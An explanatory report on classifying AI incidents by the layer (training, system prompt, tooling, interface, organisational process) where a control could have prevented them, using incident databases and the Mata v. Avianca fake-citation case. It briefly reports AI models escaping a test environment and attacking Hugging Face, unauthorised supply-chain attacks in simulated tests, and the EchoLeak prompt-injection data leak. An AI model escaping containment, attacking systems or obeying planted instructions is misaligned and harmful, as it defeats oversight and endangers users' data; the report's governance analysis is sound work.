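# Sorting AI incidents by the layer where they could have been prevented

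## What counts as an AI incident, and what are the layers of an AI system?

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system led to harm. Since 2018, several groups have kept public databases of incidents, which by late 2026 hold thousands of entries, including investment scams using deepfaked celebrities, robotaxi collisions, wrongful arrests after a mistaken face match, and court filings that cite nonexistent cases. It is often hard to tell who should have prevented a harm, because an AI product tends to pass through several organisations before it reaches anyone it could hurt.

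In a 2026 case, Rebecca Green, a patient in Australia, agreed to let an AI "scribe" transcribe her first appointment with a urologist. The software reportedly added a false claim to her medical record that she used psychedelic mushrooms. *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, the database's front page, lists her case as number 1695. The developer of the underlying model could have done more to stop it from writing things nobody had said. The company that sells the scribe could have linked each line of the note to the matching part of the recording, so that unsupported lines stood out. The clinic set the rules for checking drafts before they went on file, and the urologist, who had heard the conversation, might have caught the error. Which of them could first have prevented the harm? Should the law therefore address the company that makes the model, or the people who build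 it into a product and use it?

### Incidents and hazards

In May 2024, an expert group at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, published definitions of AI incidents and hazards that are a common starting point. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, an incident is an event or series of events in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harms that count are injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to one of those harms but has not yet done so.

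Two entries of 29 September 2026 in the OECD's *AIM*, which applies these definitions to the news, show the difference between an incident and a hazard. The incident occurred in July, when two OpenAI models escaped an isolated test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The other entry reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks on the software supply chain in 29.2% of simulated tests. This is a hazard because nobody outside the simulation was harmed. The hazard category is broad, and in November it also included Norway's limits on new data centres and a forecast that Germany will lose 800,000 jobs to automation.

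The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident differently, as an alleged event of harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that implicates an AI system. "Alleged" means that the database's editors record what public sources report without ruling on whether it is true. To decide whether an event implicates an AI system, they ask if the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. The system need not be the main cause of the harm.

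An event counts as near harm only if something outside the AI product prevented the harm. An event in which a bank employee stops a customer from sending money to a scammer using a cloned voice counts. A robot that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually does not, because a built-in safeguard prevented the harm. The database therefore normally has no record of cases where a control inside the product worked, which matters when sorting incidents by where a control could have acted. A wrong chatbot answer that nobody relied on is usually classed as an "issue", the editors' rough counterpart to a hazard.

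A near miss can therefore be an incident in one database and at most a hazard in another. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) find the same split across the field in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*. Most policy definitions require actual harm, but several broader ones include potential harm. Legislators have used even narrower definitions, limited to particular severe events.

### Where the records come from

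The Responsible AI Collaborative maintains the AI Incident Database. Anyone can submit a report, which is a news story or other public document, through a web form, and editors review it before adding it. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found that most submitters had sent only one report, and that the few most frequent submitters were current or former editors. The editors group all reports about one event under a single numbered incident, so a story about a later lawsuit over that event adds a report to the existing incident instead of creating a new one.

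In March 2025 Richards and colleagues counted 962 incidents, each with 1 to 58 reports. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) put the total at 1,460. By September 2026 the numbering on the AI Incident Database front page had reached 1697, which somewhat overstates the true count because editors retire duplicates. What gets added also depends on what the editors are investigating. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) describes 148 additions between May and July 2026, including a cluster from Kosovo, where reports of faked election videos had prompted a search back through the local press.

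The OECD's monitor is almost entirely automated. The news service Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the AI-related groups, about 1,000 a day, into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. A small model discards the groups that are clearly unrelated, and a larger one classifies the rest. The models also classify the individual articles, and the most common label among a group's articles can override the label given to the group. Another model writes the summary, fills in fields such as the type of harm, and checks whether the event matches one already on file.

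Each record in the monitor is a cluster of news articles that stays open to new articles for only four days, so later coverage of an incident can create a new record with a later date. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian health department website in June 2026, but the OECD has an entry about it for 10 November, when the prime minister's plan for an AI regulator was in the news. Under Atherton and McGregor's rules, that story would have been added to the June event as another report.

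In mid-November 2026 the OECD listed about 19,011 incidents and hazards, some 1,000 more than at the end of September, or roughly 23 new ones a day. A large share are hazards. Mengesha and colleagues counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. For *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues screened the OECD monitor's records in September 2026, keeping only those in which an AI system had contributed to actual harm. After they merged duplicates and removed events that the hand-built databases already covered, 6,129 incidents remained.

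AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) is closer in method to the AI Incident Database. Volunteers maintain it, the public submits cases, and the material comes from published sources. Its scope is wider because it also records controversies and covers ordinary algorithms. Its definition of an incident, which Sidhu and colleagues reproduce, also includes sudden public events that only potentially cause harm. Its size is the hardest of the four to determine. An old self-description, preserved on the beSpacific research blog page *AI, algorithmic, and automation incidents and controversies*, gives more than 1,000 entries. Allmendinger and colleagues ended up with 2,872 incidents from AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database together, so AIAAIC must hold over a thousand that the other lacks.

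The MIT AI Incident Tracker adds labels to incidents from the AI Incident Database and doesn't collect its own. Arcola AI runs a language-model pipeline over the database's reports and rates every incident on 13 kinds of harm, each at five levels from negligible to catastrophic, as MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* explains. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski et al., 2026) reports that the tracker covered 1,366 incidents and 5,499 reports in March 2026. The tracker's makers say their pipeline agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, but they advise treating the patterns as indicative.

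None of the four has a standard field for the part of the system where somebody could have prevented the harm. An entry in the AI Incident Database names the developer, the deployer, the harmed parties and the system. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a proposal for a more specialised database, compares the other three and finds that none has an explicit field for the mechanism by which an AI agent failed. The AI Incident Database hosts an optional classification of technical causes, but Sidhu and colleagues note that nobody has applied any classification to the whole collection. Sorting incidents by layer therefore requires reading the reports.

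### Six layers in one product

Sorting incidents by layer requires a definition of an AI system that includes more than the model. The OECD's definition covers only the machine, which infers from its inputs how to produce predictions, content or decisions. Atherton and McGregor also include interfaces, tools, data, human operators and workflows. In one of their examples, a chatbot is authorized to change account credentials, and the harm depends partly on components that are not AI.

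Suppose a furniture retailer rents a language model from an AI company and puts a customer-service assistant on its website. The assistant answers questions about deliveries, looks up orders, issues refunds and changes account details. A control is any measure that makes a harm less likely, and it can act in six places.

Pretraining is the first training of the model on a very large body of data, and the main decision is which data to use. The AI company might remove private phone numbers and home addresses so that the assistant doesn't learn any that it could give out when a stranger asks for somebody's details. Only the AI company can do this; the retailer can choose another supplier, but it cannot change the training data.

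A freshly pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions or refuse bad requests. The AI company trains it to do so in post-training, using further rounds of examples and feedback. Post-training also includes the tests that decide whether the model goes on sale. One control at this layer is to train the model to state that it doesn't have the retailer's returns policy rather than invent a plausible one. Another is to train it to resist prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material the model reads, such as a receipt a customer uploads, and the model follows them. The retailer sometimes does some of this training itself, since some AI companies let customers fine-tune a model on their own data, and a firm that downloads an open-weight model can retrain it as it likes.

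The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the customer's messages. The retailer writes them in ordinary language. They give the full returns policy, forbid legal advice, and tell the model to hand the conversation to staff if a customer mentions an injury. This is the quickest layer to correct, since changing the instructions takes minutes, but the model follows them only as reliably as its post-training allows.

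Tooling covers everything the model acts through: the order database, the refund function, the credentials and permissions for each, and the checks placed on them. The retailer, or a software firm it hires, can make the refund function reject any refund over £100 that a staff member hasn't approved. It can also require a code from the old email address before anyone changes the address on an account. These checks are conventional software, and they can work regardless of what the model writes. Atherton's roundup includes a real case that shows why account changes matter, in which a Meta support bot reportedly enabled takeovers of high-profile Instagram accounts in May 2026.

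The interface is what the customer sees and can do. The retailer's designers decide whether the chat window identifies the assistant as a machine, whether cancelling an order needs a second click, and how hard it is to find a human. In other products, this layer also includes age checks and settings for who can see a conversation.

Organisational process is the work people do around the rest of the system. Somebody at the retailer tests the assistant on last year's complaints before launch, reads a sample of its chats every week, and has the authority to switch it off, even outside working hours. The AI company has its own procedures for approving releases and acting on reports from customers like the retailer. Because two companies are involved, blaming an incident on "process" doesn't identify whose process it was.

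### Who holds the layers

The company that develops and supplies an AI system is usually called the provider, and the company that puts it to use is called the deployer. Allmendinger and colleagues take both terms from Article 3 of the European Union's AI Act, under which a person who uses AI privately is not a deployer. The AI Incident Database's editors call anyone who intentionally used the system a deployer, and in one Meta case they list the hackers as deployers alongside Meta. Since nobody expects a hacker to comply with safety duties, the Act's definition is more useful for a question about regulation.

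In the retailer's case, the provider controls pretraining and nearly all of post-training, and the deployer controls most of the rest. That division is common but far from universal. OpenAI trains the models behind ChatGPT, writes the system prompt, connects the tools, designs the app and handles the complaints, so it controls all six layers of that product. A medical scribe can involve three parties, because the vendor that supplies it to a clinic may build it on another company's model. The vendor is then a provider to the clinic but only a customer of the model's maker, and it has no more access to the pretraining data than the clinic does.

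Model-level regulation puts duties on the developers of general-purpose models, however the models are later used. Application-level regulation covers a particular use or product, such as keeping medical records, whichever model it runs on. Each can affect more than one of the six layers, and the two overlap. A model-level law can cover the provider's own approval and reporting procedures as well as its training. An application-level law for scribes could require vendors to buy only models that had passed certain tests, which would indirectly affect how models are trained. Assigning an incident to a layer therefore takes a separate rule, because knowing which company a law addresses is not enough. Under that rule, an incident belongs to the earliest layer at which a feasible control against a foreseeable harm would probably have prevented it.

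## How do you decide which layer could have prevented a harm?

To decide whether a harm was preventable, a reviewer imagines the incident with one safeguard in place and everything else unchanged, and judges whether the harm would still have occurred. Engineers can sometimes test this counterfactual judgement directly by rebuilding the incident alongside a matched control, a copy that differs only in lacking the suspected cause. Nobody has done that for most incidents in the public databases, so reviewers have to work from news stories and court papers.

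### No model, no harm

The simplest counterfactual test is to remove something and ask whether the incident would still have happened. Without the model there would have been no AI incident, and the model begins with pretraining, so a reviewer who took "earliest" literally would assign every incident to pretraining. That answer would be correct but useless. Safety engineers know the same problem from accident reports that stop at "human error". The consultancy Human Reliability (2026) quotes the chemical engineer Trevor Kletz, who thought that conclusion was "a bit like saying that falls are due to gravity".

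A fairer counterfactual adds a control instead of removing the model, since removing the model would also remove everything useful it does and leave the developer without a product. The control has to be specific, because "better training" could have prevented almost any harm. Removing home addresses from the training data, for example, could have prevented some privacy leaks but not car crashes.

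### The working rule

The rest of this report uses a working rule made for sorting these incidents, which no regulator or standards body has adopted. A layer qualifies if a control there was feasible at the time, the class of harm was foreseeable, and the control would probably have stopped the harm. Each incident's code is the earliest qualifying layer, with the last qualifying layer recorded beside it.

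A control is feasible if whoever was responsible for the layer could have added it with techniques known at the time, at a cost proportionate to the harm, and without ruining the product for ordinary users. For example, a reviewer shouldn't count refusing every legal question as a feasible control, even though it would stop a chatbot from inventing court cases.

The kind of harm has to be foreseeable, not the exact event, which almost never is. "Probably" means more likely than not, and to judge this the reviewer has to consider other ways the same harm could have happened. For example, if a voice-cloning service turned away a scammer who would have found another service within the hour, the refusal prevented very little.

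Some controls, such as a system prompt that tells the model to use a lookup tool, need two layers at once. The code then goes to the layer that would stop the harm, which in this case is tooling.

Recording only the earliest layer that could have prevented a harm would bias the results toward regulating models, because providers usually control the early layers. Recording only the last would bias them toward regulating applications, because deployers usually control most of the late ones. When the two layers are far apart, several parties probably had a chance to prevent the harm.

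Organisational process doesn't fit this order. The other five layers roughly follow the sequence in which companies build a product, but a laboratory's procedures for choosing data and tests come before training, while a deployer's procedures for checking the output come after release. If process came first in the order, nearly every incident would fall under it, because somebody at the laboratory could always have planned better. If it came last, the order would hide the decisions that the laboratory made before training.

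The rule therefore requires the reviewer to name whose process it was, and to use process as the main code only when none of the five technical layers qualifies. A deployer's check at the point of use can still be the last qualifying layer, since it happens after everything else. A drawback of this rule is that when a manager cancels a safety test and a badly trained model goes on sale, the main code is post-training, and the manager's decision appears only in the note beside it.

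### A lawyer files citations that a chatbot invented

Court filings that cite nonexistent cases are a useful example because judges write down what happened, often in detail. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on material an AI system made up. With a few exceptions, he excludes cases where this was only alleged, and the database can't include fakes that nobody noticed. It had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). A separate British tracker listed 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

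The number of cases seems to be falling. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for roughly the first half of the fourth. Some of the fall may come from delays in adding decisions. Those figures leave 944 decisions from before 2026, but Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at about 712 in late December 2025. Charlotin has apparently added more than 200 older decisions since then, so the counts for the latest quarters may still grow.

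The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*, in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca over a knee injury from a serving cart. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, needed federal cases to show that a bankruptcy had extended the deadline for suing. His firm's research subscription gave limited access to federal cases, so he asked ChatGPT, which he took for "a super search engine". He searched for one of the cases it generated, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and could not find it, but still relied on it in court. Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing on 1 March 2023 after checking its style but without reading any of the cases.

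Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers told the court they couldn't find most of the cases. Schwartz and LoDuca did not withdraw the filing, and Schwartz first admitted in late May that the cases were fake. The judge sanctioned both men and held their firm jointly responsible.

The table applies the working rule to that filing, and to a similar one from a law firm in late 2026.

| Layer | Possible control | March 2023 | Late 2026 |
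|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Change the mix of legal texts | Would not have stopped it | Would not stop it |
| Post-training | Train the model to withhold citations it can't support | Doubtful | Depends on the model |
| System prompt | Forbid citing cases from memory | Doubtful | Needs a lookup tool |
| Tooling | Match each citation against a database | Close call, no | Qualifies |
| Interface | Put a warning beside each citation | Doubtful | Doubtful |
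| Law firm's process | Let nobody file a case they haven't read | Qualifies | Qualifies |

The 2023 incident is coded as organisational process, specifically the law firm's. The interface is ruled out because a line of small print would probably not have stopped Schwartz, who carried on even after his own search for *Varghese* had failed and his opponents had challenged the cases.

Tooling is harder to rule out. Schwartz testified that he knew of free websites where anyone could type in a citation and read the decision, so the records needed for a citation check existed. But ChatGPT was about three months old, it was a general-purpose product, and OpenAI had not yet connected it to any search tool. A reviewer who thinks OpenAI should have built a legal check before letting the model answer legal questions would code the case as tooling, which would move the main code from the law firm to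 the AI company.

Foreseeability depends on how broadly the reviewer describes the harm. The judge called the fake cases an unprecedented circumstance. English professional bodies began publishing warnings about chatbots only in the months that followed, and the three quoted in the High Court of Justice's *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025) date from October 2023 to January 2024. A firm could fairly say that in March 2023 it did not expect software to make up precedents, but it had reason to expect that an unread citation might be wrong, and the federal rules already required a reasonable inquiry before anyone signed a filing. The broader description is the right one here, because reading the cited case protects against both invented precedents and other citation errors.

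By late 2026 the main code has moved to tooling, and the firm's process is the last qualifying layer. Hicks describes a service that the nonprofit Free Law Project launched in 2024. It compares every citation in a document with more than 18 million on file and flags those it can't find. A company selling a legal assistant could run this check on every draft. The check establishes only that a case exists. If a lawyer cites a real case for a point it doesn't support, somebody has to read the case to catch the error, so the main code goes back to process.

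Giving a model legal documents to draw on is a weaker control than rejecting citations that match no source. The UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, who found that research tools of this kind still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. Newer tools may do better, but specialist products appear in Charlotin's database, including CoCounsel and a LexisNexis assistant in decisions from April 2026.

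Post-training might now qualify too. Charlotin told Robert that better models and tools explain most of the decline. If a lawyer used an old model when the same company had already trained one that would not have invented the case, then post-training is the earliest layer that could have prevented the harm. Reviewers can seldom tell which model a lawyer used. Of the 50 most recent decisions in the database in early May 2026, only four identify a tool, and one of those names two possible tools.

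The answer has changed even more for people who represent themselves. They have no firm whose process could qualify, and under the EU's definition a private user isn't a deployer. If one of them filed an invented citation in March 2023, it would therefore get no code, but the same filing today is a tooling case. Codes move towards providers as controls become cheaper and better known, so a reviewer needs to date the controls as well as the incident.

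### The same case under other rules

A reviewer who looks for the most proximate cause picks the last act before the harm, which in *Mata* was LoDuca's signature. (Lawyers use "proximate cause" more loosely, for a cause close enough to the harm to carry liability.) This choice is attractive because somebody visibly did something wrong. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* (Wong and Pawlicki, 2025), a paper on radiotherapy, explains that event-based analysis concentrates on the most visible factors, which tend to be close to the accident and among front-line staff. If the review stopped at LoDuca, the firm would still have limited access to federal cases, and the next lawyer there would face the same temptation.

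Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, look for causes inside the AI system as well as around it. Their framework is for agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks by interacting with the world, and it has three kinds of cause:

- System factors stay the same from one use to the next. They include training data, learning methods, the system prompt and the "scaffolding", which is the code that connects the model to users and tools.
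- Contextual factors belong to the particular use, such as an unclear task, excessive permissions or a web page with planted instructions.
- Cognitive errors are observable failures to notice, understand, decide or act properly. Ezell and colleagues place these closest to the incident, but hold that they arise from the other two.

ChatGPT in early 2023 was hardly an agent, but the framework fits *Mata* well enough. The cognitive error was the fabrication. The contextual factors were a user who kept asking for more cases to support a shaky argument and the lack of a connected case database. One system factor was that nothing checked the output. This analysis is informative, but it doesn't produce a single code. Ezell and colleagues did not intend it to; they want the categories to show different people what each could fix. The categories also don't match the six layers. Scaffolding is a system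 factor and permissions are a contextual factor, but this report puts both under tooling, and none of the three categories covers an organisation's own procedures.

Ezell and colleagues' own example shows how much evidence a causal account can need. EchoLeak was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, in which hidden instructions in an email led the model to reveal confidential data. Researchers reported it and Microsoft fixed it. From public information, Ezell and colleagues could tell that the scaffolding had blocked neither the instructions nor the leak. They could not tell whether the model had failed to distinguish the hidden text from a genuine request, or had identified it as malicious and complied anyway. Finding out would require activity logs and records of the model's reasoning. Identifying what could have prevented a harm sometimes doesn't require that evidence.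 Here, a filter that blocked the outgoing data would have worked in either case.

In James Reason's 1990 model of accidents, defences are stacked like slices of Swiss cheese, and harm gets through when the holes line up. Wong and Pawlicki explain his distinction between active failures, which occur close to the accident, and latent conditions, which lie deeper in the organisation and can produce many different errors. Schwartz's reliance on a case he couldn't find was an active failure. The latent conditions were the limited subscription and the practice of having one lawyer do the work and another sign it. On this view, the firm should fix the latent conditions first. The High Court took a similar view in *Ayinde*. It held that lawyers must check AI research as they would a trainee's work, and also required heads of chambers and managing partners to take "practical and effective measures".

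The working rule takes its layers from this tradition, and it shares a weakness that Wong and Pawlicki describe. Adding defences helps less when a single cause can defeat several at once. Schwartz eventually asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case and got the answer yes, but this check added little protection because it relied on the same model as the original answer.

Nancy Leveson's 2004 systems approach is the most serious challenge to any single code. She treats safety as a property that comes from how a system's parts interact, so an accident can happen even when no part has failed. Whoever controls a process needs a goal, the power to act, an accurate picture of the process, and feedback on its current state. In *Mata*, the picture was wrong because Schwartz believed he was using a search engine. The feedback also broke down when Avianca's lawyers challenged the cases, because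 LoDuca forwarded their reply to Schwartz without reading it and Schwartz didn't tell him what it contained. An investigator following Leveson would redesign those links and decline to name one root cause.

Many safety researchers agree with her on that last point. Wong and Pawlicki use the term "root cause seduction" for the habit of searching for one or a few causes, and Peerally (2016) calls the idea of a single root cause in medicine "flawed reductionist". The objection is sound when a reviewer uses the code to explain an incident. A reviewer who uses it only to record where somebody could have stepped in is claiming less, and can list several layers for one incident. Even then, the code leaves out interactions. If two AI agents each behave as designed and cause harm together, a reviewer may find no single layer that qualifies, and should say so instead of picking the nearest one.

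In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for placing liability on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have avoided the accident at the lowest cost. In *Mata* that was plainly Schwartz, who could have checked his citations in a few minutes on a free website. Across more than 2,000 decisions taken together, it may instead be the provider, which has to build a citation check only once. Lawyers have to repeat theirs for every filing, and people without a lawyer may not know that they need to check anything.

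Calabresi's test and the working rule can give different results. An incident may be coded to post-training because a control there was feasible and effective, even though a deployer could have achieved the same thing at a fraction of the cost. So coding an incident to an early layer doesn't establish that the provider should bear the cost, or that a law should start at that layer.

### Hindsight and disagreement

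All three tests require a reviewer who knows the outcome to judge what people could have known beforehand. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff tested how well people do this. He gave participants short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas, and asked how likely each of several outcomes had been. Some participants were first told that one of the outcomes had occurred. They rated that outcome as more likely than participants who hadn't been told, and they judged different facts in the account to be important. In another experiment, he asked people who knew the outcome to answer as if they didn't, and they still overestimated what they would have known.

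Telling reviewers to ignore the outcome is therefore a weak remedy. A better one is to have any reviewer who calls a harm foreseeable cite evidence from before the event, such as a warning, a test result, a similar incident or an existing rule like the one on signing filings in *Mata*.

Experts disagree about whether a harm was preventable even when they have far better records than a news story. In a 2001 study by Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer, fourteen trained physicians reviewed the files of 111 patients who died in seven American veterans' hospitals and rated whether better care could have prevented each death. They judged almost 23% of the deaths among patients receiving active treatment to be at least possibly preventable, but only 6% probably or definitely so. The reliability of the ratings was 0.34 for two reviewers, on a scale where 1 would mean full consistency. After adjusting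 for the differences between reviewers, Hayward and Hofer estimated that only 0.5% of patients would have lived another three months in good cognitive health with the best care.

The study's percentages are specific to medicine and shouldn't be applied to AI, but AI incidents raise the same two problems. First, changing the threshold from "possibly" to "probably" preventable cut the count by almost three quarters, so the working rule sets the threshold at more likely than not. Second, many of the patients were so ill that preventing one error would have gained them little time. Similarly, blocking one chatbot achieves little if the user opens another.

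AI incident records make agreement harder still. Turri and Dzombak (2022), in *Why We Need to Know More*, found that the databases relied on observable features, such as sector and location, and captured too little about underlying causes. The AI Incident Database hosts several classifications, which Sidhu and colleagues attribute to an assumption that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. Published counts of where incidents begin also use their own categories, which rarely match the six layers. Reviewers should therefore record, alongside each code, the specific control they had in mind, who could have added it, and the evidence that it was available at the time, so that a second reviewer can check the decision.

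## What do existing studies show about where incidents begin?

No study appears to have classified a large set of public AI incidents by the earliest layer at which someone could have prevented them. Several have classified incidents in related ways, such as by which part of a system failed or whether a person meant to cause harm, but their results seem to conflict. Depending on the study, most incidents come from how people use AI, errors in the AI's own output, or the software around the model. Much of the conflict comes from differences in which incidents the researchers included and how they defined where an incident begins.

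### Misuse or malfunction

In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) combined the AI Incident Database with AIAAIC and kept 499 incidents in which a generative system was at fault. Two of the researchers practised on a random tenth of the incidents, coded the rest independently, and discussed every disagreement until they reached consensus. They don't report how often they disagreed.

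Of the 499 incidents, 301 were coded as failures of use, 118 as failures of development and evaluation, 112 as failures of design and 9 as failures of release. These figures add up to more than 499 because an incident could have several codes. The most common specific failure was malicious use, which appeared in 198 incidents, or about two in five. The next most common were problematic collection or use of data (86), undisclosed or unwelcome use, such as students cheating with AI (80), and hallucination (56).

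Allmendinger and colleagues got nearly the opposite result. They wanted to know whether companies warn investors about AI risks, so from 9,001 incidents they kept the 1,901 in which a provider or deployer had filed reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission both before and after the event. Of these, 1,107 arose in the system's capabilities, meaning its own outputs or behaviour, 472 in its interaction with people, and 315 in wider systems such as labour markets. (The breakdown leaves out seven incidents whose risks had disappeared from the company's next filing.)

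The language model Claude Opus 5.5 coded every incident, and the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5 independently coded a tenth of them. Their agreement on where the harm arose was between 0.73 and 0.80 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. A separate check against a human coder is more reassuring, because two models from the same company may make the same mistakes. In that check, agreement on 100 incidents was 0.92 for all the labels taken together.

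The choice of incidents probably explains much of the difference. Anonymous scammers aren't registered with the SEC, and people who make deepfakes for private purposes don't count as deployers. Three-quarters of the 9,001 incidents involved no registered company. OpenAI is also missing, although Allmendinger and colleagues link it to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft account for 76% of the remaining incidents, and many of those involve older technology such as driver assistance.

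Older systems and generative ones also tend to cause harm in different ways. In 2024 Velázquez and colleagues analysed 639 incidents involving AI of all kinds. According to Li and colleagues, Velázquez's team found that most of the harm was not malicious and fell on the person using the system. In the generative set, by contrast, most incidents harmed people who had never used the system. Failures also varied by type of output. Hallucination was common among systems that produce text, while malicious use was the leading failure for images, video and audio.

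The MIT tracker's labels show that the share of intentional incidents has grown. On the AI Incident Database's site, they cover 988 incidents, of which 416 were intentional and 560 unintentional. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Incident Overview* now labels about half of incidents intentional. That share rose every year from 2021 to 2025, according to the repository's *Incident Timeline*, and image, voice and video generators now account for around half of reported incidents. AI agents may lower the intentional share, since 62 of the 72 incidents that *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) counts as "in the wild" had no attacker. None of these shares is a rate of harm because, as Mengesha and colleagues point out, raw counts also depend on how widely people use a product and how readily incidents get reported.

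### Four meanings of "begin"

The studies would produce different results even for the same incidents, because they code different things. Li and colleagues coded the failures that "most proximally" contributed to the harm. Under Allmendinger and colleagues' codebook, coders record the first layer at which harm occurred. The MIT labels record who or what a report presents as the main cause, and when the risk occurred.

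Suppose a scammer uses a voice-cloning service to imitate a man's daughter and persuades him to send money. The service worked as designed, so this is malicious use under the first scheme, human interaction under the second, and human, intentional and post-deployment under the third. These labels are reasonable, but none records whether the service could have checked that the daughter had agreed to the cloning. A count of misuse is therefore little help in determining whether the provider or someone downstream could have stopped it.

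The MIT timing label is the easiest to misread, because it doesn't show whether training caused an incident. It places 958 of the 988 incidents after deployment and only 22 before. An incident usually requires that somebody was harmed, and few people encounter a system before its release, so a flaw that dates from training will nearly always appear as a post-deployment incident.

The label for who caused the incident has a similar problem. It is "AI" in 699 cases and "human" in 281, but its definition counts choosing poor training data as a human cause, so a biased hiring tool could reasonably go under either. The fourth meaning of "begin" comes from a study of workplaces, discussed below, that uses a counterfactual.

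### Technical causes, from outside and inside

The AI Incident Database classifies technical causes using a taxonomy called Goals, Methods and Failures. Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, explain how annotators can use it when nobody outside the company knows exactly what went wrong. The annotator first records what the system was for, such as face recognition, which news reports nearly always mention. The annotator then uses earlier incidents with the same goal to help infer which technology the system used, and uses the goal and technology to infer the likely technical failures. Annotators mark each label as "known" or "potential" and attach the passage that supports it.

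Annotators with PhD-level expertise labelled the first 41 incidents. They found an average of 3.78 technical causes per incident and marked 51% of their labels as only potential. Pittaras and McGregor do not report how closely the annotators agreed, and had not yet added organisational causes.

The collection has grown since. The most common known failure in the AI Incident Database is generalisation failure, in which a system copes badly with conditions unlike those it was trained on (68 incidents). Next are unsafe exposure or access (47), lack of transparency (42) and distributional bias, a skew in the data (39). However, the labelled incidents mostly involve older AI. Autonomous driving is the most common known goal (37 incidents) and face recognition the second (24), ahead of chatbots (18).

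In *Compound AI System Reliability*, Paul and Nandy (2026) collected 150 incident reports with a documented root cause, 97 from open-source projects and 53 from businesses. Both classified every report, and their agreement reached a kappa of 0.84 after two rounds of reconciliation. They traced 38 incidents to retrieval (finding documents for the model to use), 31 to the text the model generated, 29 to tools, 28 to the software that coordinates the components, and 24 to the connections between components.

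In one of these incidents, a scheduled job changed the software that indexed a company's documents without changing the matching software that processed users' questions. The system kept retrieving documents, but irrelevant ones, and the model wrote fluent wrong answers from them for nine days until a user complained. The cause was in the tooling, but a news story would probably have called this a hallucination, and a reviewer working from that story would have looked for a better-trained model.

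Paul and Nandy's figures can't be compared directly with the public databases, though. They included only systems with at least two AI components, which favours failures between components, and they left out organisational failures. A report could also qualify because it had alerted an on-call engineer, even if no one was harmed. The same applies to Microsoft's internal records, where *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) finds that infrastructure is the main cause of incidents in the company's language-model services.

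### Developers, deployers and blame

de Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, tried to establish how often developers were responsible. They started with 1,256 incidents from the AI Incident Database, and GPT-5 identified 286 that had happened at work. In 214 of these, the AI was doing one of the tasks on their list, such as legal research.

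They also asked 202 workers and 197 developers what an AI system should be like for each task, using twelve pairs of opposite traits such as imaginative and practical. They then used GPT-5 to judge from news reports whether each incident would still have occurred if the AI had shown the opposite trait. They counted an incident as caused by a mismatch if the model judged that it would not have occurred and workers had wanted that opposite trait. 179 of the 214 incidents (84%) met both conditions. Two researchers reviewed the model's answers for 100 incidents, and their agreement with the model was 0.90. The reviewers could see those answers while judging them, which is an easier test than coding the incidents from scratch.

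An incident can involve several tasks, and the 179 incidents contained 378 mismatched ones. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues attributed 293 of these to developers and 85 to other causes. (They give the developers' share as 74%, but these counts make it 78%.)

The counterfactual question resembles the one in the working rule, but it involves changing a trait of the system instead of adding a control. The most common mismatch was an AI that gave "basic" answers when workers wanted "precise" ones. A precise system would have avoided almost any error, so it is almost guaranteed that the answer to whether the incident would still have happened is "no". That answer doesn't identify anything a developer could feasibly have done. The attribution to developers is even weaker, because it rests on the preferences of surveyed developers who hadn't necessarily built any of the systems involved.

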